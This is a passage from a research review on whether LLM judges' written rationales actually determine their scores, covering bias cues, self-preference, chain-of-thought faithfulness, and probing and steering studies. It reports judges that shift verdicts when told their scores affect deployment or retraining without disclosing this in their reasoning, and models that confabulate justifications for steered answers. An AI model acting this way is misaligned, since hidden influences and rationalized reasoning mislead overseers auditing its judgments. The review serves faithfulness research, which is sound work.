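The judge of the bleach advice fails this test, because its probability of giving a 4 was 0.69 overall but 0.2 after a rationale that mentioned the problem.

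The definition also works poorly for the judges that Tapwal and colleagues used, which ran at temperature 0 and so always gave the same explanation and verdict for the same input. In the blind condition, the texts alone determine the verdict, so the explanation adds no information about it and every judge passes, even one that invents its reasons. When the labels vary and we condition only on the texts, nearly every judge whose verdicts depend on the labels fails, because an explanation normally makes clear which summary won. It therefore helps predict the verdict whether or not it discloses the label's influence.

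Tapwal and colleagues measure whether verdicts and explanations stay stable when the labels change. They don't try to verify the equation, and their measurements don't depend on it. They call such stability necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge could ignore every label and still reach its verdict without using its own rationale.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

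In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) planted a cue about the consequences of the judges' scores. Three judges each labeled 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts, for 18,240 judgments. One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent removal, or that high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

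In the headline result, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged 150 subtly harmful responses from the safety benchmark HarmBench. The model called 33.1% of them unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the deployment prompt, a fall of 9.8 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make judges stricter. On the same benchmark, the warnings about low scores moved verdicts by at most 7.1 points.

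This experiment comes closer to the self-judging case because the distilled model writes a long draft before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched those drafts for words such as "retrain", "decommission" and "consequence". They found no matches in 4,560 judgments and concluded that the bias is invisible to anyone reading the reasoning.

One reason for caution is that the model may have had little to disclose. It ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of its verdicts would have changed even with the same prompt, and a fall of 9.8 points amounts to about 15 responses. On WildGuard, another safety benchmark, the deployment prompt made the same judge slightly stricter on all four types of response. The shifts in the other two judges are more convincing because those judges ran at temperature 0, but they wrote no draft to search for an admission.

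The keyword search may also not have worked as intended. Its keywords included "permanently", "production" and "consequence", which are ordinary words in a discussion of dangerous chemicals. A few of the thousands of drafts about harmful requests would likely have matched by accident, but the search found none. Even a working keyword search could miss a paraphrase.

### Whether silence makes a rationale idle

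If a judge's verdicts follow a cue that its reasons never mention, the reasons may still have affected the verdicts, because a cue can work by changing which flaws the judge notices.

Take the judge of the bleach advice again, which gives a 4 with probability 0.2 when it notes the problem and 0.9 when it doesn't. Suppose that a label saying a professional cleaner wrote the answer makes the judge less alert, so that it notes the problem in 10% of runs instead of 30%. The chance of a 4 becomes

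$$0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.83$$

compared with 0.69 before. The label has added 14 points, no rationale mentions it, and its whole effect runs through the rationales. Anyone who typed "bleach damages wool" into the judge's paragraph would still bring the score down.

In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, reasoning that never mentioned a hint still carried some of its influence, which suggests that this happens in practice. A result from Tapwal and colleagues is at least compatible with that. When they showed judges two copies of the same summary under different labels, the judges called a tie more than 97% of the time. A label may influence judges only when the texts differ, although the judges may also have called ties because identical texts are easy to recognize.

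Whether to call such a rationale unfaithful depends partly on what a reader wants from it. It fails the conditions set by Barez and colleagues because it doesn't disclose a critical cause. There is good reason to be this strict. If the label determines which flaws the judge lists, the list misleads readers about what would change the verdict, which matters to anyone auditing the judge for bias. But the omission of a cue doesn't show whether the rationale drives the score.

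This reply only works when the judge writes its reasons before its verdict. It could apply to the drafts that Gupta and colleagues searched, and to a self-judging model that follows the original prompt. It doesn't apply to the explanations in the studies by Marioriyad and colleagues, where the judge gave its verdict first. To test whether a cue works through the written rationale, an experimenter could collect rationales written under one label and have the judge score the answer under the other label with those rationales in place. If the score follows the rationale rather than the new label, the cue was working through the text.

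### Cues that nobody has to plant

The prompts in a self-rewarding loop don't normally contain invented dates or warnings about deployment, so these experiments show that judges can be poor at disclosing influences but don't identify the influences that matter in the loop. Some cues are in the answers themselves, such as length, which can easily differ between two answers by the same model. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and found that 4% to 11% of the baseline judges' verdicts moved toward it. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, which suggests that a judge may present length as a virtue such as detail.

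Authorship is another natural cue. Many studies report that judges favor their own answers (self-preference), but those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate the two possibilities. On math problems where only one of two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time. Judges made this mistake less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict.

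Judges can favor their own output even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass specific tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, but when code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own code as for code from unrelated models. It may simply have misread the problem the same way when judging as when writing the code. Such a misreading could also distort a model's choice between two of its own answers if only one contains the mistake.

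Recent judges still respond to authorship labels. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models judged sets of 20 story ingredients that a model had picked from a fixed list of 200, so the sets carried no trace of writing style. All ten scored sets labeled as their own higher than sets labeled as another model's, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had actually picked the ingredients. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely told the sets apart.

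Hiding the author doesn't have the same effect with ordinary prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers more favorably than outside judges did, and hiding the author's identity removed only about 8% of the bias. Both results make sense if unlabeled self-preference depends on something in the writing. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this. It measured how much more often a judge chose its own answers than a panel of other models chose them. For Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting both models' answers in the same style cut that excess from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. These judges output only a letter, so the result doesn't bear on written reasons.

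The "something" may be familiarity. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity}(y \mid x) = \pi(y \mid x)^{-1/T}$$

Wataoka and colleagues compared judges' choices with people's choices on pairs of chatbot answers. Most of the judges they could measure favored low-perplexity answers, meaning those whose tokens the judge gave higher probability on average, more strongly than people did. For most of these judges, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself. This is a correlation, since nobody changed an answer's perplexity while keeping its quality fixed, and the comparison with people only partly makes up for that. Pombal and colleagues also link self-preference to a judge's ability to recognize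 its own text, so low perplexity may not be the whole explanation.

For a self-judging model, the difference between authorship and familiarity is crucial. The model wrote both answers in every preference pair, so authorship can't favor one over the other. If it adds the same bonus $b$ to both scores, the difference is unchanged:

$$(s_1 + b) - (s_2 + b) = s_1 - s_2$$

The bonus could still raise both answers to the maximum score and produce a tie, but it can't favor one over the other. Familiarity can affect which answer wins, because the model finds some sampled answers more predictable than others. The judges in Wataoka and colleagues' study had to write an explanation before giving a verdict, so familiarity could have affected the verdicts through the explanations or independently of them. An explanation would probably describe a predictable answer as "clear" or "natural", and that description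 might be accurate. DPO then raises the winning answer's probability, so if familiarity helped it win, similar answers will be even more familiar to the judge in the next round.

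## Experiments that remove, move or change the written reasons

Planting a cue can reveal what a rationale leaves out, but testing whether the rationale affects the score requires interfering with the rationale itself. The easiest way is to stop the judge from writing one.

### Judging without a rationale

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistently 13 language models compare answers. For each of 650 questions, every judge compared all 15 pairs of six answers in both orders. A judge is inconsistent on a pair if its verdict depends on which answer comes first. In the hard version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. A self-judging model has much the same task, since it also ranks several attempts by one model.

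The main prompt asked for a detailed explanation followed by a verdict, and a second prompt asked for the verdict alone. Most judges became less consistent without the explanation. On the hard pairs, the results for Qwen3-30B got 52% worse, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Feng and colleagues attribute this difference to ability, calling DeepSeek-V3 a top-tier model and Qwen3-30B a weaker one. But in their main results, where both judges wrote explanations, Qwen3-30B was inconsistent on 41% of hard pairs and DeepSeek-V3 on 47%. Since the two were about equally good at the task, ability does not easily explain why only Qwen3-30B got worse without explanations.

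Consistency is an indirect measure of whether the written reasons affect the verdicts, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. DeepSeek-V3 could also have changed many of its verdicts without becoming less consistent overall.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy instead. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, they compared small Qwen3 models with thinking mode on and off, using RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In thinking mode, the model writes a draft before its verdict. With thinking on, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60% to 79% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems, but only from 95% to 96% on ordinary chat. Thinking also made its verdicts more consistent when the researchers planted cues such as a claim that most people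 preferred one answer. However, when the cues were labels naming the author, the model was slightly less consistent with thinking on for difficult chat comparisons.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran a similar comparison on three benchmarks, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The gains were mostly in math and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, where the judge sometimes did worse. The researchers conclude from reading individual cases that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, is redundant when the better answer is obvious on the surface, and hurts when the judge brings in irrelevant considerations.

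The harmful cases suggest that the content of a draft can drive a verdict, at least in the wrong direction. But this is an impression from selected examples, and a judge could write something irrelevant and go wrong for another reason. The pattern across tasks probably matters more for self-judging models. The original self-rewarding procedure was built around general instructions, where there is often nothing to verify, so its rationales may have made less difference than these math results suggest.

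### A narrower spread of scores

Removing the rationale also changes how certain the judge is. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines the probability that a judge assigns to each score from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers, the standard deviation of this distribution averaged about 0.8 points without reasons and about 0.3 points after a brief explanation. The spread also narrowed for Llama-3.1-8B in every reported setting.

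A rationale may determine the judge's score, so that a different rationale would have led to a different score, or it may only make the judge overconfident in a score it already favored. Suppose that without a rationale, a judge gives an answer a 2 with probability 0.4 and a 4 with probability 0.6, and that with a rationale, it is almost certain of its score every time. If rationales determine the score, about 40% of them might lead to a 2 and 60% to a 4. If they only increase confidence in the favored score, nearly all of them will lead to a 4. The judge is almost certain after any single rationale in both cases, so only repeated sampling can distinguish them.

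Wang and colleagues generated one rationale per answer, always choosing the most probable next token, so their figures for the spread fit both readings. Their accuracy figures show that the extra certainty was often unjustified. When they used the average of the score distribution, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 79.3% of RewardBench pairs correctly without reasons and 72.7% with them. Judges without reasons did better in 30 of 40 such comparisons, although reasons usually helped when a judge had to choose directly between two answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge loses the information in its initial uncertainty when it commits to one line of reasoning. That explanation fits the first reading, because a rationale can determine a score even when that score is wrong.

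Better evidence for the first reading comes from majority voting. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge that writes an evaluation before choosing an answer. Its average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 65.0% from one run and 68.1% from a majority vote over five, so the runs must sometimes have reached different verdicts. The judges in *Cherry-pick Override* were almost certain of their verdicts once they had written their reasoning. If this judge is similar, its runs must have disagreed because it wrote different rationales, at least for some answers, presumably the close calls. The part of the rationale that decides the verdict could still be as short as the opening sentence.

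### Content or computation

Even a large effect from removing the rationale wouldn't show that its content matters. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and later tokens can use the results of earlier ones. A judge that writes a hundred words before its score therefore does much more computation than one that scores immediately, whatever the words are. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained models to solve problems with a row of meaningless dots before the answer. The models couldn't solve the same problems when they answered immediately. They needed special training to benefit from the dots, so dots may not help an ordinary judge, but this needs to be tested.

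Jayarao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the amount of computation alone explains the gains. Running the 4-billion-parameter judge three times without thinking and combining the verdicts tripled the computation but added at most 1.6 percentage points of accuracy. Thinking added up to 19 points with only 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation. However, each repeated run starts from scratch, whereas written thinking lets the model build on what it has already computed. Meaningless text of the same length might also allow some of that.

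Several changes to the rationale would help to separate content from computation. For the judge of the bleach advice, they would look like this:

| Change | What the experimenter does | What to expect if the content matters |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replaces the rationale with dots of the same length | The score is about what it would be with no rationale |
| Paraphrase | Rewords "bleach damages wool" without changing the claim | The score stays the same |
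| Truncation | Cuts the rationale off after each sentence and asks for the score | The score moves when the sentence about bleach arrives |
| Inserted error | Changes the claim to "bleach is safe for wool" | The score rises |
| Reversed assessment | Replaces the criticism with praise | The score rises, probably by more |

None of these tests is enough alone. A judge that ignores its rationale passes the paraphrase test, so a steady score after paraphrasing is informative only if the score moves when the claims change. Filler can also affect the score itself. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) gave judges an answer together with another model's reasoning for it. When they inserted true but irrelevant statements into that reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to call the answer wrong, and false statements had a stronger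 effect. Filler made of real sentences could therefore lower a score simply by making the rationale look incoherent.

Most of these tests go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham and colleagues truncated models' reasoning, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with filler. They studied models answering questions rather than judging answers. How much the models relied on their reasoning varied greatly between tasks, and filler didn't help the way real reasoning did.

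Later work has concentrated on truncation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites Lanham and colleagues, among others, for the view that models settle their decisions early and that the rest of the text has little effect, but this claim is stronger than their mixed results support. The paper revisits the question by asking models in repeated games for a verdict after each sentence of their reasoning. It assumes that the verdict probabilities will fluctuate if the reasoning is needed, but they could also climb steadily, as they would if each step made a proof more convincing. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) also treats the sentence as the unit of reasoning. Yu and colleagues' truncation results varied from task to task, so they fall between the view that models need the reasoning and the view that they decide early.

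### When the test changes the mechanism

The most detailed study of inserted errors is *Schrödinger's CoT*, by Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add pairs of three-digit numbers. They prepared 256 pieces of reasoning in a standard format. The reasoning for 435 + 111, for example, is 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546.

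In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one digit in the model's written reasoning and looked at what the model wrote next. If 511 became 611, a model that relied on its written steps would continue with 641. Averaged over the different steps, the model followed the change 39.3% of the time. At the end of the reasoning, where it only had to copy the total, it copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Kang and colleagues conclude that when the model gave the original total, it had already determined its answer independently of the text. This may be too strong, because the earlier steps were still there and the model could have recomputed the total from them.

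They then let the model continue freely after an error. In 73% of the 60 continuations they read, it pointed out the mistake and corrected it. In 3% it carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. In 23% it reached the right answer in a way that looked like justification. It sometimes ignored its own faulty steps or invented a step to cancel the error, as when it turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500 − 325.

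The corrections show a problem with the usual way of scoring such tests, by whether the final answer changes. A model that corrects an inserted error ends up with its original answer, so its reasoning seems to have had no effect even though the model responded to it. Kang and colleagues add that even a correction could be a rationalization, if the model detected only that the text no longer led to the answer it already had.

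Their last experiment suggests that altering the written reasoning also changes how the model processes it. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one, on 20 ordinary additions. They then forced the model to use those patterns while it read altered reasoning. On the step they examined most closely, the model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention could adjust. With patterns recorded from altered runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention doesn't by itself explain the increase. The model seems to use this written step normally, but an error in the text seems to make it rely on the step less.

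A test that inserts errors into a judge's rationale could therefore make the rationale look less important than it is. The problem may be worst for factual claims, because the answer is in the prompt and the judge can easily detect a false statement about it. An edit to a remark about clarity or tone would be harder to detect, since such a remark has no single correct version.

### The nearest tests on judges

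Arguments from an outside source can change a judge's scores considerably. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each of 200 answers to commonsense questions, and 17 models rated the answers' plausibility from 1 to 5. On questions about social situations, OpenAI's models gave an average rating of 3.1 with no argument, 3.7 after an argument for the answer and 1.9 after one against it. The other models' averages moved the same way, to 3.6 and 2.2. Both kinds of argument add text for the model to process, so extra computation can't explain why the ratings moved in opposite directions.

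This is close to a reversed assessment, but GPT-4o's arguments were part of the prompt, and the models may have treated them as information from the user. The models' own reasons could have less influence than these arguments, or they could have more, as Macar and colleagues' results with inserted sentences suggest.

In one experiment, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) changed the answer instead of the rationale. Reversing the response to a health question, with the conversation and grading criterion unchanged, reversed the judge's verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If a judge is this insensitive to the answer, a small effect from changing the rationale might be weak evidence about rationales in particular.

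*Judging in Latent Space* contains the closest test of a judge's own reasoning. Yuan, Liang and colleagues trained a judge to reason in a sequence of vectors instead of words. Each vector blends the representations of several possible tokens, and the judge uses about 64 to 79 vectors, while a comparable judge writes 580 to 720 tokens. For 398 pairs of answers, another model edited one criterion in the grading rubric to favor a particular answer. The researchers measured the judge's log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing the favored answer to the probability of choosing the other.

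Editing the rubric raised the log-odds by an average of 4.58. The researchers then restored the original rubric but kept the reasoning the judge had produced under the edited one. The log-odds were still 2.75 higher than with the original reasoning, which means the odds were about 16 times as high. Like swapping rationales between answers, this separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of what the judge is given to read. The reasoning accounts for 2.75 of the increase, and changing the rubric with that reasoning in place accounts for the other 1.83. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect, so the judge was responding mainly to content.

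This is good evidence that a judge's intermediate reasoning can drive its verdict, but weaker evidence that the particular reasons in it do. The written evaluations used to train this judge end with a paragraph that names the better answer, so the last few vectors may simply contain the verdict. Transplanting only the early part of the reasoning had little effect, which fits this explanation. The judge's reasoning also consisted of vectors rather than ordinary text, so the result may not apply to the short written justifications in a self-rewarding loop.

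### The missing experiment

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that edits or swaps a judge's own written rationale and then measures the score. This is the most direct test of whether rationales drive scores, and it would not be difficult to run. (Tapwal and colleagues' Proof-Before-Preference, which locks a judge's notes before it scores, would make such edits especially easy.)

For a self-judging model, the experiment could start from 1,000 preference pairs that the model has just labeled. The model would write 20 rationales for each of the 2,000 answers, stopping before the score. The experimenter would delete any stated total or running count of points, since the model could otherwise copy it. A separate model that never sees the scores would then sort the rationales by how favorable they are. The experiment would require 40,000 rationales, fewer than the 6,942 × 4 × 3 = 83,304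 evaluations that the second round of the original procedure needed at minimum.

The model would then score every answer under seven conditions:

- an ordinary rationale for that answer from another run
- no rationale
- dots of the same length
- a paraphrase
- the first sentence alone
- a rationale with one important claim changed
- a reversed assessment, with the most critical rationale for the winning answer and the most favorable one for the losing answer

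Reversed assessments from the model's own runs have a big advantage over edited ones. The model wrote each one about that same answer, so it contains no foreign error to detect, and the problem that Kang and colleagues found should mostly disappear. When an answer is so good or so bad that all 20 rationales agree, the experimenter could ask the model to argue the opposite case. The experimenter should report those results separately, because an unchanged score might only mean that the model recognized a forced argument.

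The main measure would be how often the winner changes. Because many scores are close, some winners will change even with an ordinary rationale from another run, so that rate is the baseline. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 3 percentage points. Suppose the winner changes in 15% of pairs with another ordinary rationale, 16% with a paraphrase and 60% with a reversed assessment, and dots give about the same scores as no rationale. That would mean the rationales drive the rankings. If reversed assessments changed only 17% of winners, the rationales would have little effect on the rankings, provided that reversing the answers themselves did change the scores. A figure such as 30% would mean that the rationales decide the winner mainly when the scores are close.

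A longer version of the experiment could test whether the effect carries over into training. The experimenter would train one copy of the model on pairs labeled with real rationales and another on pairs labeled with dots in place of the rationales, then compare the two copies' answers.

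## Measurements inside the model: whether the verdict is settled before the reasons are written

Swapping rationales would show whether a score responds to them, but not what the model had already computed when it began to write. A judge processes the question, the answer and the rubric before it produces its first word, and it may have a score by then. Researchers look for early verdicts by recording the network's activations and by changing them while the model runs. Most of this work is on models that answer questions or choose actions. The two studies of judges below had the judge score without writing reasons, so they give only indirect evidence about self-judging models.

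### What the tools can establish

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has its own list of a few thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer updates. The last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe is a formula that predicts something from the activations by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. A researcher could record a judge's activations just before it writes each of 500 rationales, fit the weights to predict which answers later got high scores, and test the formula on 500 new answers. If the predictions are good, the activations contain information about the coming score. The model may still not use that information, just as a mechanic can estimate a car's speed from its engine noise even though the noise doesn't turn the wheels.

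Activation steering tests whether the model uses a signal found in its activations. The researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model writes, which pushes them in a chosen direction. If this changes the answer more often than random pushes of the same size, the direction can influence the answer. But a hard push can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, so steering is stronger evidence that a signal can affect the answer than that it normally does.

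Ablation removes part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero. If the model can no longer judge, it needed that part. But it may have needed the part for everything else too, so the researcher also has to test unrelated abilities and remove random parts for comparison.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that a model's reasoning happens mainly in its activations and that the written text reveals only part of it. But the paper treats results from probes alone as suggestive and gives more weight to interventions.

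### Answers that a probe can read in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models from 2024: two versions of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible and whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at that final colon. They averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and took the difference:

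$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe measures how closely a new set of activations points in the direction $w$. AUC measures the probe's accuracy as the chance that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models and the average gain in accuracy when the models reasoned first. The last column shows how often a model changed a correct answer when the researchers replaced its reasoning with a subtly altered version that supported the opposite answer.

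| Task | Probe AUC | Gain from reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | none | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points | 18–40% |

The probes worked best where reasoning helped least, which makes sense if models work out easy answers while they process the question and harder ones while they write.

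The probes also seem to have picked up the models' own leanings, not just the right answers. Qwen 2.5 3B got 78.8% of the anachronism questions right, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.996. A probe that only detected real anachronisms would have done much worse, because it would have mispredicted the answers the model got wrong.

In the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed the activations toward the opposite answer at every token after the prompt. This changed answers more often than pushes in random directions at right angles to $w$, especially in the larger models. The random pushes also changed some answers, but their effect leveled off at around 50%, as we would expect from a model reduced to guessing.

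Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer. In one sports example, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer that followed. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the changed answers, and in a random sample of 200, the conclusion followed from the stated premises in 52. In 108, the premises were false and the conclusion didn't follow from them either. Strong steering garbles the text, so gentler steering would probably give a higher share of coherent justifications.

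Cox and colleagues argue that the cases with true premises and the wrong conclusion show that the answer bypassed the written reasoning. But they concede that the steering was still on when the model wrote its final answer, so it may have influenced that answer directly.

The confabulated cases are ambiguous for a different reason. Steering may have changed the answer and the text separately, or it may have produced the false premise about Messi, which then produced the answer. In the second case, the written reason would affect the answer, much as a misleading author label could change a score by changing which flaws a judge writes down. Giving the steered text to the unsteered model would be a simple test. If that model also reached the wrong answer, the text alone would be enough to change the answer.

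The results were weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. Its probes were much less accurate on every task except anachronisms, and steering along the probe direction worked barely better than steering in random directions. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out more of the answer in the text. The original self-rewarding procedure used an ordinary model with short rationales, which is more like the five models with strong early signals.

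### Decisions to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger early signals in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. On two benchmarks, When2Call and a set built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or respond without one. Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations.

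The probe's predictions got worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. Its predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the model may have changed its decision while reasoning, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, according to the paper's summary. The effect depended heavily on the setting. At full strength, steering GLM-Z1-9B toward a tool call on BFCL changed 79 of 100 decisions, while steering it away from one on When2Call changed 11. At the weakest strength, steering changed as few as 3. A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so the effect was specific to the steering direction.

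In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified such changes and agreed on the category for 58 of Qwen's flips toward a tool call on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen had invented facts or user intentions to support the call. When steering pushed Qwen away from a call, it typically hesitated at length, which is harder to describe as rationalizing a settled choice.

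Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that these models can encode a choice before they deliberate, but one of their comparisons suggests that the deliberation matters too. On When2Call, the strongest steering toward a tool call flipped 62% of Qwen's decisions when the model reasoned first and 29% when it didn't. For steering away from a call, the figures were 49% and 18%. If the decision were complete at the start and the reasoning had no effect on it, turning the reasoning off should have made little difference. The researchers steered the model at every token, so a longer text also meant more steering, but much of the change still seems to have built up while the model was writing.

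### A settled answer or the next word

Suppose a model is working out which of five people committed a crime and is about to write "It could be Anna". The activations just before "Anna" must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe trained to predict the final culprit will succeed at this point if Anna turns out to be guilty, even if the model is only listing suspects.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated these two signals. They gave Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the runs that ended correctly. If the first candidate named in a run was wrong, they recorded the activations one token before that name. They then trained two probes of the same design, one to predict the name about to appear and one to predict the final answer. They also tested Qwen on a public set of logical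 deduction problems, but there the right answer had sometimes already appeared in the text.

| Model and task | Next name (chance level) | Final answer (chance level) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, puzzles | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, puzzles | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

On the puzzles, the probe predicted the next name from Qwen's activations with accuracy 73 points above chance, but its accuracy for the final answer was less than 4 points above chance. It could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, and 86% of the time one token before. It could recover a faint copy of the right answer's signal that the researchers had added to the activations, so weakness alone doesn't explain the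 low accuracy. It could still have missed an answer that the model encodes in some other form.

Han and colleagues also report an opposite result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, probes predicted its final answer at 63 points above the baseline, but the next letter at only 23. They predicted the final answer at 40 points above the baseline even before the model had referred to any option. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer. This experiment differed from the puzzle experiment in its model, task, positions and type of probe. An attempt to find out which of these differences mattered failed because some probes didn't train properly.

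This objection doesn't apply to much of the earlier evidence. The main probes in both earlier studies used activations from before the reasoning, often hundreds of tokens before the answer, so they can't have been detecting an answer that was about to appear. The puzzles were also poorly suited to finding early answers, since Llama did no better than chance when it answered them without reasoning. Cox and colleagues' probes were also weakest on logical deduction. The almost perfect predictions that Esakkiraja and colleagues got at the end of the reasoning are more vulnerable to the objection, because the model was then about to act.

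The steering results from Cox and colleagues also still stand. Han and colleagues tried steering, but their method failed a basic check, changing none of 400 answers, and they explicitly don't count this against the earlier results. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one name with those from before another. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, while the final answer changed in 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. A model can therefore be made to mention a different candidate without changing its conclusion.

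A probe that can predict a model's answer doesn't show that the model has already decided on it. Suppose a judge's rationale about the bleach advice opens with "The answer is short and clear" and ends with a score of 2. Activations from before the rationale might predict the opening praise, the final score, or both. The opening and the score agree in most rationales, so a single probe couldn't distinguish them. A researcher would need to collect many rationales that start favorably and end with a low score, or the reverse, and train separate probes for the opening and the score.

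### Early leanings that the reasoning can overturn

A real early leaning may still change. Answers to the anachronism questions were the easiest to read from inside the models, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, only 2% to 14% of those answers changed. The models could evidently answer without written reasoning, but they often followed reasoning that contradicted their early leaning. Cox and colleagues call such an answer "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons can overturn it.

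In the original self-judging procedure, the model evaluates each answer three times using the same prompt, so all three runs start from an identical state. If the scores are 4, 4 and 5, that state cannot have determined which run would produce the 5. Even the best possible probe could recover only the probability of each score, $P(s \mid x)$. The verdict is settled in advance only when one score has a probability close to 1, so the close calls that decide many training pairs are the least likely to be settled.

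Even a predictable score can depend on its rationale, because the rationale may be predictable too. Suppose the judge of the bleach advice, whose chance of giving a 4 is 0.2 if it notes the damage to wool and 0.9 if not, notes it in 95% of runs. The chance of a 4 is then

$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.235$$

Someone who predicted "not a 4" before the first word would be right about 76% of the time. But deleting the sentence about wool would raise the chance of a 4 to 90%. The early activations would predict the score because they predict the reason, and the reason would drive the score. An accurate probe can't rule this out, so the text-level experiments are still necessary.

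### Inside judges that score directly

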